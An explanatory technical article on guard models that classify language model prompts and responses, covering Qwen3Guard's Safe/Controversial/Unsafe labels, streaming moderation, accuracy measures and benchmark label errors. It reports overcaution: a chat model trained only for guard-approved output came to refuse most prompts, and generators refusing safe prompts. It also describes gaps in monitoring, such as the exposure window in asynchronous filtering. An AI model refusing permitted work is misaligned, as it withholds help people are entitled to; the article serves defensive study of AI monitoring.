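# Three-level and multi-class safety classification of language model outputs, and moderation during streaming

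## What a guard model does, and why labels and timing matter

A guard model is a classifier that labels the safety of users' requests to a language model or of the language model's answers. A different model, the generator, writes the answers. The operator (the company or institution that runs the product) places the guard alongside the generator and decides how to respond to each label. It may refuse the request, withhold the answer, show a helpline number or only keep a record.

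Most openly released guard models before 2025 labeled text only as safe or unsafe, and they needed the finished text first. Both limitations cause problems in products. Qwen3Guard, which the Qwen team at Alibaba released in 2025, adds a middle label, Controversial, and one of its two variants classifies an answer while the generator is still producing it.

### Tokens, prefixes and streaming

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it processes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and appends it to the text. The part of the response written so far is called the prefix.

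For each token, the language model computes a vector called the hidden state, which is several thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model, and revises it layer by layer until the final version yields the probabilities for the next token. In the usual design, the hidden state depends only on the current token and those before it. The hidden state at the fortieth token is therefore a kind of numerical summary of the first forty, and a guard can classify it before the response is finished.

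By default, OpenAI's developer interface generates the entire output before sending any of it. Because long outputs take time, the interface also offers streaming, which lets a product show the beginning of a response while the generator produces the rest. Most chat products stream because waiting for a full answer "feels slow and breaks engagement", as pranav_pratik (2025) writes in *Real‑Time AI Streaming with Azure OpenAI and SignalR* on Microsoft's developer blog.

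### Prompt moderation and response moderation

Prompt moderation labels the user's message, and response moderation labels the answer, with the message as context. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, treats these as separate tasks because users generally ask for information and assistants generally supply it. In its example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. An unsafe request with a safe answer is just as common. In Qwen's published example for Qwen3Guard, the guard labels a request for bomb-making instructions Unsafe and the assistant's polite refusal Safe.

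Llama Guard is a language model. Its input contains an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of forbidden kinds of content, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token and, if the content is unsafe, lists the violated categories on the next line. The probability of the first token also serves as a score. Guards of this type suit finished text. They work well for prompts, since the user has finished typing, but a streamed response is incomplete until the end.

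### One harmful response, judged at the end

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the family is away, and the generator complies with a 400-token answer. At 50 tokens a second, the answer takes eight seconds to generate. The opening is neutral, and the first usable instruction comes at token 60, a little over a second in. The guard receives the complete text at eight seconds and correctly labels it unsafe.

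If the product streams the answer, the user has by then received nearly seven seconds of instructions. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls this an exposure window. The operator can wipe the screen, but the reader may already have copied the text, and wiping isn't possible in voice chat, one of the applications that *PGuard* (2026) lists. If the product holds the answer back instead, the burglar gets nothing, but holding text back delays every response to protect against a few. Someone who asked for a pancake recipe would also wait eight seconds, plus the guard's own running time.

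Cloud services offer both choices as settings, usually with a compromise in which the filter checks the text in pieces. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's Bedrock service. The synchronous mode buffers one or more chunks of the response and scans them before release, while the asynchronous mode releases each chunk immediately and scans in the background. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as it stood in October 2024, described the same two modes, with buffering as the default. In the asynchronous mode, Microsoft guaranteed a stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or roughly 170 words of English, which is enough for a short set of instructions.

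Some of the pressure to show text before checking it comes from developers who dislike the delays of buffering. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for programmers who find that text from Microsoft's service arrives slowly and in big chunks, includes a remedy that some users have reported, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter.

An operator could in principle keep an older guard and run it again after every token. For the burglary answer, that means 400 runs over an ever longer text. The guard would also have to classify half-sentences, although it was trained on complete responses. OpenAI warns developers that partial completions may be harder to evaluate, and when a developer requests moderation scores along with a response, the scores arrive only after the full output is available. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of the prefix "To build a bomb,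 first you must", which contains no instruction, though most of its likely continuations do. A guard that classifies only the text so far can pass this prefix, even though a guard that predicts the continuation should flag it.

Designers disagree about how much text a guard model needs to reach a verdict. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that a guard should judge whole sentences because single tokens carry fragments of meaning and produce unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) check every token before releasing it, and they object to judging by chunks because it delays intervention.

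### One borderline response, two operators

The right label for an answer can also depend on the product. An answer about how much paracetamol is dangerous might state the dose at which the drug begins to damage the liver, explain that a person may feel well for the first day, and urge anyone who has taken that much to go to hospital at once. A medical information service exists to give answers like this, and blocking one could delay urgent treatment. The operator of a homework tutor for ten-year-olds, however, can reasonably want the product to withhold the figures and direct the child to an adult.

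A guard with two labels must serve one of these operators badly. Labeling the answer safe lets the tutor show something it should block, while labeling it unsafe makes the medical service withhold something it is meant to provide. More accurate training would not help, because the operators have different policies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) attributes unreliable training and evaluation to the same kind of policy differences, which lead guard models and safety datasets to give similar texts conflicting labels. Its Controversial label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Both operators can use the same guard, with the tutor treating Controversial content as Unsafe and the medical service treating it as Safe.

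The medical service could instead rewrite Llama Guard's entry on self-harm to permit toxicity information, since the guard takes its list of forbidden content as input. This is more precise than a middle label, but the operator must write good policy text, and the guard must follow wording that may not have been in its training data. Deleting the entry would be cruder, because it would also let through encouragement to self-harm. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a third approach, in which the filter grades violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Customers set the blocking threshold for each category, separately for prompts and responses. The default blocks medium and above.

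A filter with adjustable levels can still block legitimate material. A customer of that service, JDA (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the violence filter stopped a forensic engineering firm's search tool from returning forklift accident cases, although court records and insurance claims contain the same descriptions. This is one unverified complaint, but it shows that a threshold's usefulness depends on how the classifier grades text. If the classifier grades a factual accident report as severely as a threat, an operator cannot allow the report without also allowing the threat.

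### Counting errors

Researchers compare guards using a few standard measures. By convention, "positive" means unsafe, so a true positive is an unsafe response that the guard flags, and a false positive is an acceptable response that it flags. The invented test below has 100 responses, 20 of them unsafe.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
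| Acceptable response | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are in fact unsafe: 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the guard flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that the guard flags: 8 of 80, or 10%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one figure, their harmonic mean:

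F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A guard that flagged all 100 responses would have perfect recall and 20% precision. The ordinary average of the two is 60%, but F1 is 33%.

Most guards produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the guard flags a response. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe responses but usually also flags more acceptable ones, so recall rises while precision tends to fall. Inan and colleagues therefore report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Its best possible value is 1.

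F1 depends heavily on how common unsafe responses are. Suppose an operator uses the same guard, with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, in a product where one response in a thousand is unsafe. Out of 100,000 responses, it catches 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and flags 9,990 acceptable ones, so its precision drops below 1%. The false positive rate is therefore often more informative than F1 for an operator with mostly harmless traffic. Kavumba and colleagues report both, measuring the false positive rate on harmless responses whose wording closely resembles that of unsafe requests.

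The measures also depend on whose policy determines the correct answers. Suppose that six of the eight false positives in the table are borderline answers like the one on paracetamol, and that we now use the children's tutor's policy to determine the correct answers. The guard's labels stay the same, but those six become true positives. Precision rises from 67% to 92%, recall from 80% to 85%, and F1 from 73% to 88%, while the false positive rate falls to about 3%.

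None of these figures measures timing either. Flagging the burglary answer at its last token counts as a true positive, just as flagging it at token 60 does. Moderation during streaming therefore needs separate measures of when the guard flags an answer.

### From Llama Guard to token-level guards

Before 2023, an operator who wanted a filter could use a social media moderation tool such as Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity and insult, or the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft. Inan and colleagues objected that these applied a fixed policy and did not separate the user's role from the assistant's. In December 2023 they released Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further trained on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, with six harm categories. Llama Guard and OpenAI's service each did better on data that followed its own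 policy. On Llama Guard's response test, Llama Guard scored 0.953 by area under the curve and OpenAI's service scored 0.769. On OpenAI's dataset, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service scored 0.856. Llama Guard overtook OpenAI's service there, with 0.872, only after the researchers added descriptions and a few examples of each category to its input.

Llama Guard's successors widened its coverage but kept the two labels, safe and unsafe. Llama Guard 3 had 14 categories, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B*, and followed a hazard taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) extended the family to conversations about images. Llama Guard 4 handles text and images in one model and still returns safe or unsafe with a list of violated categories, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. ShieldGemma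 and WildGuard, both from 2024, likewise worked on complete text. Commercial services already offered graded severity. The Microsoft tool that Inan and colleagues tested in 2023 returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category. In 2025, Qwen3Guard combined a three-level scale with token-by-token judgement in one openly released family. Several of the 2026 designs concentrate on streaming. They include StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues built at the Japanese company SB Intuitions to forecast harm from a prefix, and *PGuard*, which extends streaming moderation to generators that handle images as well as text.

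## Severity levels, harm categories and scores

Qwen3Guard reports a severity level and a harm category, and it computes both from probabilities that also show how confident the classifier is. Operators use the severity level to decide how strongly to react and the category to choose the type of reaction. For example, a helpline number is appropriate for a response about self-harm but not for one that copies song lyrics. Confidence helps operators decide when to send a response to a person or a slower model for review.

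### Severity and confidence

Severity and confidence are easy to confuse because both can appear as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a three-level classifier assigns these probabilities to two responses:

| | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Response B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Response A is almost certainly Controversial. Response B is more likely Unsafe than Safe, but only slightly, as might happen with a slangy message that could be a joke or a threat. An operator could reasonably show A with a warning and send B to a reviewer. If the operator instead reduced each row to one number, counting Safe as 0, Controversial as 0.5 and Unsafe as 1, A would score 0.50 and B 0.525, and the two would look alike.

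Scores from two-label guards have a similar problem. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, follow the developers of Google's ShieldGemma in computing such a score from the guard's raw values z for its two possible answers:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

A high score reflects the classifier's confidence that the text is unsafe as its training data defines it, not how harmful the text is. Under a policy that forbids insults, a crude but trivial insult might score 0.99, while an ambiguous question about explosives scores 0.6.

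### Qwen3Guard's labels and output

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines Unsafe content as harmful in most scenarios and Safe content as safe in most scenarios. Controversial content falls in between, and whether it is harmful depends on context. Strict mode counts Controversial content as Unsafe, while loose mode counts it as Safe. The report also defines eight harm categories for both prompts and responses, and a ninth for prompts only.

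| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Violent | Instructions or advice for violence, including making or getting weapons; depictions of violence |
| Non-violent Illegal Acts | Guidance on crimes such as hacking, theft or unauthorised drug production |
| Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | Any sexual imagery, reference or description of people, including illegal or unethical acts |
| Personally Identifiable Information | Unauthorised disclosure of addresses, medical records, passwords and similar details |
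| Suicide & Self-Harm | Encouragement of, or methods for, suicide, self-harm or dangerous activities |
| Unethical Acts | Hate speech, discrimination, harassment, threats, defamation and other immoral content |
| Politically Sensitive Topics | Deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures |
| Copyright Violation | Unauthorised copying of novels, scripts, lyrics and other protected works |
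| Jailbreak (prompts only) | Attempts to override the generator's system prompt or conditioning |

A jailbreak is a way of manipulating the generator, so responses have no corresponding category. If the manipulation works, the response gets the category of whatever harm it contains.

Several of these categories are very broad. A battle scene in a novel depicts violence, and a sex education leaflet contains sexual references. The severity level therefore has to separate the leaflet from pornography. But the three severity definitions are the same for every category, and the published policy doesn't define where Controversial begins in a category such as Violent, so an operator has to find out by running examples.

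Qwen3Guard-Gen writes its verdict as short lines of text. In Qwen's bomb-making example, the verdict on the request reads "Safety: Unsafe" and "Categories: Violent". For a response, the guard adds a third line, "Refusal: Yes" or "Refusal: No". For the polite refusal, the labels are Safe, None and Yes. The operator's software must extract the labels from the text, which could fail if the guard departs from the format. Mozilla.ai's library, according to its documentation page *qwen3 guard*, treats the text as invalid if it finds no severity label.

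The refusal line shows whether a safe response is a refusal or an answer with no harmful content. A refusal of a prompt labelled Safe suggests that the generator is too cautious. The Qwen team also used the line to train a chat model, Qwen3-4B. When they rewarded the model only for output that the guard labelled Safe, its refusal rate on a test set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. They then added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, and the refusal rate dropped to 5.3%. One independent judge still rated 98.1% of the answers safe, but another rated 86.5% safe.

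### One category or several

A multi-class classifier assigns each text exactly one class, while a multi-label classifier evaluates each class separately and can assign several labels or none. Qwen3Guard's severity level is multi-class, since a text can't be both Safe and Unsafe. Harm categories are harder to treat this way because they can overlap. A post that publishes a woman's home address and urges readers to threaten her belongs under both Personally Identifiable Information and Unethical Acts.

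Multi-class classifiers usually apply the softmax, which divides the exponential of each raw value by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results add up to 1. Multi-label classifiers usually apply the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to each raw value separately. Suppose the classifier gives the post a raw value of 3 for each of the two categories that fit and −3 for each of the other six. The softmax turns each 3 into 0.496, while the sigmoid turns it into 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the softmax version reports neither category and the sigmoid version reports both.

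Qwen3Guard-Stream uses a softmax for categories, so at each token a higher probability for one category leaves less for the others. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes its categories as text, so it can name more than one, and Qwen's sample code collects every category name it finds into a list. The model still gives only one severity level for the whole text. If it reports Controversial with two categories, the operator can't tell which of the two made the text Controversial.

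Dataset builders also have to choose between one label and several. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), a paper from NVIDIA, includes a conversation about posting a bomb to a friend, labelled as both illegal weapons and criminal planning. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard for finance, medicine and law, and gave each training text either one of 13 harm categories or a label for harmless content. Three language models labelled each text, and the researchers kept it only if at least two chose the same category, so they discarded a text that all three considered unsafe if each chose a different category. This filter removed 4.8% of the generated specialist samples. It makes the labels cleaner, but it probably removes texts with several harms more often than texts with one.

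### Levels with an order

Safe, Controversial and Unsafe have an order, but a softmax classifier treats them as unrelated classes. Qwen3Guard-Stream trains with cross-entropy, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the correct class is Unsafe and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, whether the other 0.8 goes to Controversial or to Safe. In strict mode, which counts Controversial as unsafe, the guard still flags the text if it predicts Controversial, but lets it through if it predicts Safe.

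Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, built the order into the classifier itself. Their guard, which runs on the Singapore government's AI Guardian platform, has six harm categories and allows a text to fall under several. Four of the categories have two levels:

| Category | Level 1 (milder) | Level 2 (more severe) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Ideation (thoughts of self-harm) | Action, including suicide |
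| Misconduct | Socially unacceptable behaviour | Illegal behaviour |
| Hateful | Discriminatory remarks | Outright hate speech |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | "Not for all ages" |

Insults and violence have a single level. For each graded category, the classifier outputs the probability p₁ that the text reaches at least level 1 and the probability p₂ that it reaches level 2, with p₂ never larger than p₁. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.3, the text has a 10% chance of no violation, a 60% chance of being exactly level 1 and a 30% chance of being level 2.

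This design penalises large errors more than small ones. Suppose the correct label is level 2. A classifier that outputs 0.9 and 0.1, in effect choosing level 1, has a loss of 2.4. One that outputs 0.1 and 0.1, in effect choosing no violation, has a loss of 4.6, because both of its probabilities are wrong.

Category-specific levels are also easier to interpret. A school counsellor would understand "ideation" and "action" as levels of self-harm content, whereas "Controversial" could mean either, or something else. Microsoft's per-category severity scales have the same advantage, and they let an operator be strict about sexual content and lenient about violence even when one text contains both.

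When a guard has more outputs, they are more likely to conflict. Tan and colleagues added a separate safe-or-unsafe output, which disagreed with the category outputs on about 4% of examples. Using the highest category score as the overall verdict would remove the conflict, but they kept the separate output because it improved overall accuracy and because developers often want only a single verdict. An operator who uses both the overall and category outputs needs a rule for texts that are labeled safe overall but also hateful.

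### Middle labels and annotators' doubts

Ghosh and colleagues included a middle label, Needs Caution, in the Aegis taxonomy before Qwen3Guard had one. They added it so that a system wouldn't have to treat ambiguous text as unsafe and block it. Needs Caution accounts for 3,461 of the about 26,000 labels their annotators assigned, more than any single harm category.

The Aegis guards output only safe or unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard on the data, a defensive one that counted Needs Caution as unsafe and a permissive one that counted it as safe. On the Aegis test set, the defensive model had an F1 of 0.85 and the permissive model 0.76. On OpenAI's test set, the permissive model did better, with 0.77 against 0.68. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, was almost the same for both models, at 0.941 each on the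 Aegis set and 0.844 and 0.847 on OpenAI's. The two models seem to have ranked texts about equally well and differed mainly in where they drew the line between safe and unsafe. To move that line, an Aegis operator has to switch between the two models, while a Qwen3Guard operator can keep one model and change how the product treats the middle label.

A middle label can also combine texts that need different handling. The annotation guidelines in *Aegis2.0* (2025), a later version of the dataset, instruct annotators to choose Needs Caution when they aren't sure whether a text is toxic or when the context is insufficient. The label therefore covers both text that annotators understand but that is acceptable only in some products, and text that they couldn't interpret. An operator might want to show the first kind and review the second, but the experiments in *Aegis2.0* count both as safe.

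The Controversial label has a cleaner definition, but in practice it may also mix mildly harmful texts with texts that are hard to understand. The Qwen team assigned it to training texts on which a stricter and a looser model disagreed, and either kind of text can cause such a disagreement.

### Severity as a number

Some guards, such as BingoGuard (2025), grade severity more finely. Ding and colleagues object that these guards first decide whether a text is unsafe and grade it only if it is. The extra step takes time. An operator can also relax the guard by ignoring the lower grades but can't make it stricter, because texts judged safe in the first step have no grade.

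FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues built at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and ByteDance, gives every text a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. The scale has five bands of 20 points, from benign to extreme, with written criteria for each category. The criteria include how clear the harmful intent is, how complete the harmful action is and how far the harm could spread. An operator can set the threshold at 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate or 60 for loose, or use a small set of labelled examples to choose it.

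Because most public datasets label texts only as safe or unsafe, the researchers had a strong language model score each text using the written criteria. They then rescaled each score into a range matching the dataset's original label. For example, if the range for unsafe texts ran from 40 to 100, a raw score of 30 on a text labelled unsafe would become 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58. During the final stage of training, FlexGuard gained or lost one point for the category and up to two for the score, depending on how close the score was to the target. If the target was 80 and FlexGuard answered 60, it received one of the two points available for the score. FlexGuard is therefore trained to predict severity, whereas p(unsafe) measures confidence.

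To test guards at different levels of strictness, Ding and colleagues assembled 4,000 prompts and responses and labelled each with one of the five bands. Although they tuned the open models' cut-offs separately for each level of strictness, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% between strict and loose enforcement, and BingoGuard's varied by 15.7% between its best and worst settings. Ding and colleagues report that FlexGuard was more accurate and more stable.

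Some of Qwen3Guard's drop would happen to any guard, because the share of unsafe items changes with the enforcement setting. Half of the test items are benign and the other bands are equal in size, so 50% of the items count as unsafe under strict enforcement but only 25% under loose enforcement. That change alone would lower the F1 of a guard with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate in both settings from 0.90 to 0.82. FlexGuard was also trained on the same five-band scale that the test uses, while Qwen3Guard was trained on a different policy. The result is therefore good evidence that a fixed label transfers badly to a different scale, but weaker evidence that a score is better in general.

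A score can also look more precise than it is. A language model proposed labels for this test set, and the trained annotators who checked them agreed with the labels on 69.9% of the prompts and 63.2% of the responses. With that much disagreement, the difference between scores of 52 and 57 probably means very little.

### Guards that read a written policy

An operator can also describe the rules in words and have the guard apply them. Llama Guard already allows this, but guards trained on one list of forbidden content may not follow another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the research model DynaGuard, both from 2025, are designed to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained a guard for this purpose on 19 taxonomies with 167 policies, including human resources rules from technology companies and rules for education. They varied the list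 of policies in the input across examples so that the guard couldn't memorise a single list.

The tests measured how often each guard correctly judged content safe or unsafe, and how often it chose the right category from the list it was given. Four of the test sets used policies from GSPR's training data, and four used policies absent from that data.

| Model | Safety, familiar policies | Category, familiar policies | Safety, new policies | Category, new policies |
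|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 78.6% | 1.8% | 91.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 84.4% | 51.6% | 90.7% | 47.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 79.7% | 63.3% | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained as a guard | 83.9% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| GSPR, based on Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 77.9% | 93.1% | 79.9% |

The guards with fixed categories recognised unsafe text well but were poor at classifying it under categories other than their own. On one test set, Qwen3Guard made the right safety decision 98.6% of the time but never named the right category. The answer format partly explains this, since Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 used its own fixed format whatever list of categories it received. An operator who rewrites Llama Guard's policy may find that the guard doesn't follow the new wording.

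The ordinary Qwen3-8B model did much better than Qwen3Guard at naming categories, although both come from the same model family. Training on a fixed taxonomy seems to have made Qwen3Guard worse at applying a new one. GSPR outperformed the ordinary Qwen3-8B on new policies by only about three percentage points.

Reading and reasoning about a policy also takes longer. GSPR generates an average of 78 words per verdict in its Qwen3 version and 34 in another, compared with one or two for Llama Guard 3. That delay may be acceptable when checking a finished response, but generating a paragraph after every token would be far too slow for streaming.

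### One verdict in three products

Suppose a user asks how to check a pill for fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and the generator explains how to use a test strip. Qwen3Guard-Gen might label the response Controversial, assign it to the category Non-violent Illegal Acts, and mark it as not a refusal. A drug-safety charity, a general chat assistant and a school tutor could each handle this verdict differently.

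| Verdict on the response | Drug-safety charity | General assistant | School tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial, Non-violent Illegal Acts | Show | Show with a link to medical advice | Withhold and suggest the school nurse |
| Controversial, Suicide & Self-Harm | Show with a helpline and alert a staff member | Show with a helpline | Withhold and alert a counsellor |
| Controversial, Copyright Violation | Show | Withhold and offer a summary | Show and log for review |
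| Unsafe, any category | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

The charity uses loose mode with one extra step for self-harm. The tutor's rules are close to strict mode, with an exception for copyright because pupils often need to quote the books they are studying. If each response has at most one category, an operator's complete rules for responses fit in 17 entries: one for Safe and two for each of the eight categories. Someone without technical training can read them and notice a mistake.

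### What a middle class leaves out

The charity's rules can also let through answers the charity doesn't want, such as advice on getting into someone else's email account. That advice is also a Non-violent Illegal Act, so the charity's product will show it if the guard labels it Controversial. No setting can then allow the test-strip answer and block the hacking answer, because both have the same category and severity level. A written policy can separate them in one sentence, by allowing information that reduces the risks of drug use and blocking help with any other crime.

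A score would help only if the two answers differed in severity. It would be more useful for distinguishing between drug answers. The charity might want to show instructions for a test strip but have a nurse check any answer that suggests a dose. If the guard scored these answers 45 and 55, a threshold of 50 could separate them, whereas the Controversial level would cover both. Mozilla.ai's library converts Qwen3Guard's levels into a risk score, with 0 for Safe, 0.5 for Controversial and 1 for Unsafe, but this adds no information, so a threshold of 0.1 has the same effect as a threshold of 0.4. Thresholds on the underlying probabilities can be finer, and *PGuard* sets them separately for each category, but they adjust how much confidence the operator requires without changing the definition of harm.

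Severity levels and risk scores can miss violations of rules that are unrelated to harm. For example, a school may forbid its AI tutor to write pupils' essays, but an essay on photosynthesis is Safe in both strict and loose mode and would score close to 0 on a risk scale. Only a guard model given the school's policy could detect the violation.

A fixed middle class is much less work for the operator, though. To choose a good threshold for a score, the operator needs labelled examples from the product's own traffic. With a written policy, the operator has to word it carefully and test whether the guard follows it. With three levels, the main decision is whether to show Controversial content, and an operator can make it on the first day and reverse it without retraining anything. Three classes also take little compute, since a small classification head can produce three probabilities for every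 token as the response arrives.

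## Test sets and accuracy measures for complete responses

Researchers test nearly all guards on the same ten or so public test sets. The Qwen team took most of its English suite from WildGuard, and Kavumba and colleagues followed the same settings. Published scores are therefore easy to compare, but they all depend on the same labels, and people disagree about many of them.

### The standard sets

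The table lists the main datasets for responses and two for prompts. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) draws on several of them for GuardZoo, a pooled benchmark of 32,460 conversations. A size beginning with "at least" is the number of texts from that dataset in GuardZoo. Most sizes include training data, so the test portions are smaller.

| Test set | Texts | Labels | Known weakness |
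|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (responses) | 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, from prompts meant to provoke harm | People judged each answer together with its question; 14 harm categories | Annotators agreed on only 81.68% of safety labels |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 82,000 questions with two answers each, by one account | 19 harm categories and three severity levels | No guard in Qwen's comparison has an F1 above 70.5 |
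| HarmBench (both) | Harmful and adversarial prompts, with responses | Harmful or not; its developers built it to test generators | Several guards score above 97 on the prompts, which hardly separates them |
| WildGuardTest (both) | About 5,000 labels on ordinary and adversarial conversations | People labelled harm and refusal | Crowdworkers agreed only moderately on a sample of the wider dataset |
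| XSTest responses | Includes acceptable answers worded much like unsafe requests | WildGuard's developers released the response version | Deliberately hard, so error rates are not typical |
| Aegis 2.0 (both) | At least 9,219 | People and a jury of language models; includes Needs Caution | Needs Caution has to become safe or unsafe before scoring |
| ToxicChat (prompts) | At least 4,984 real conversations | Toxicity and jailbreaking | Some responses are missing or empty |
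| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | At least 1,679 texts in English | OpenAI's own guidelines | More permissive than Aegis |

Test sets differ in what they label. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, BeaverTails labels the question and answer as a pair, so a request for a bomb recipe followed by a refusal is safe. Many other datasets label the harmful request itself as unsafe. Anyone who merges the two kinds of data without accounting for this difference will train a guard on contradictory labels. The same paper reports 81.68% agreement between BeaverTails annotators, so a lead of one or two points on that set probably means little.

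Papers can report different sizes for the same set. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) lists SafeRLHF as having 82,000 questions with two answers each, or 164,000 pairs, while Li and colleagues report more than 200,000. The two papers may have used different releases, so it is worth checking that two SafeRLHF scores come from the same items before comparing them.

Professional annotators and a jury of several language models produced the Aegis 2.0 labels, according to *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026). A guard that resembles the jury models may therefore score higher on this set than its usefulness to an operator would justify.

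Guards also differ in how much of each dataset they were trained on. Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the training portions of WildGuard's data, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and tested it on the test portions of all four. This is normal practice, and the test items were new to StreamGuard. But it had already learned those datasets' policies, which gives it an advantage on these tests over a guard trained on different policies.

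### Sets in other languages

The Qwen team used two further sets to compare guards across languages. One is RTP-LX, which it ran in 40 languages. RTP-LX mainly tests for toxic language, and a specialised toxicity filter can beat a general guard on it. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Perspective scored 97.1 on the English part, while Llama Guard 3 scored 48.5. On the OpenAI Moderation set, Llama Guard 3 was ahead, with 78.7 against 69.4. A guard's score can also depend heavily on the language. In Qwen's tests, WildGuard-7B had an F1 of 93.9 on English RTP-LX prompts and 17.3 on Arabic ones.

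Kumar and colleagues built the other set, PolyGuardPrompts, by having GPT-4o translate the WildGuard test data and copying the English safety labels to the translations. It has about 29,000 prompt-and-response pairs in 17 languages. That is about 1,700 per language, so the 5,000 labels in WildGuardTest probably include several per conversation. To check the result, they sampled 50 texts per language from their training and test data and asked three crowdworkers to judge each one.

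The crowdworkers' agreement on safety had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the majority labels for the English originals and their translations agreed almost perfectly, at 0.94. The translations seem to have preserved whatever harm readers saw in the originals, even though individual readers disagreed about what was harmful.

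A translated test set is limited to what people wrote in English. *PL-Guard* (2025), which presents a manually annotated Polish alternative, points out that *PolyGuard* relies heavily on machine translation. Translated American prompts are unlikely to test a guard on Polish slurs or disputes about Polish history.

### Mistakes in the labels

Mo and colleagues relabelled all of GuardZoo's texts under a single list of 15 harm categories. Three language models from different companies labelled every text, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on both the text's safety and its exact categories. The models disagreed on 12,327 texts (38%), and human annotators resolved those cases. Many of the disagreements may have been about categories alone, so the rate of disagreement about safety may be lower. The 38% also doesn't include errors that all three models shared, and the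 annotators couldn't correct these because they reviewed only the disputed texts.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its own prompt guard, makes a stronger claim about bad labels. The developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with the labels in English test sets. They judged that the label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the guard in 648, and left 41 unresolved as ambiguous. Most of the disagreements were over prompts that were labeled harmful but that the guard let through. The developers blamed the label for 77% of those, but for only 3% of the prompts that were labeled harmless and flagged by the guard.

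Some of the developers' examples are convincing, since it is hard to see why "Write a plan for world domination" should count as harmful. Others depend on the operator's policy. One prompt asks in Spanish how to "stalk" a photo on Facebook, and the developers call it safe because looking at public photos is legal. An operator worried about harassment could reasonably keep the original "harmful" label.

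The developers used their own policy as the standard and had an interest in the result. They also reviewed only the cases counted as the guard's errors, so they could not find cases where the guard and the test set were both wrong, and their corrections could only raise the guard's score. The smaller model's F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953. The review is good evidence that bad labels are common in these sets, but weak evidence for the 51.5% figure.

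### Where each set draws the line

Even carefully checked labels can conflict if the people who wrote them followed different policies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* plots the precision and recall of several guards on several sets to show this. WildGuard-7B fits the Aegis prompts well but flags too many of the OpenAI Moderation prompts. F1 scores from the same report show that other guards have the opposite pattern:

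| Guard | Aegis prompts | OpenAI Moderation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 90.3 | 74.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 70.3 | 82.1 |

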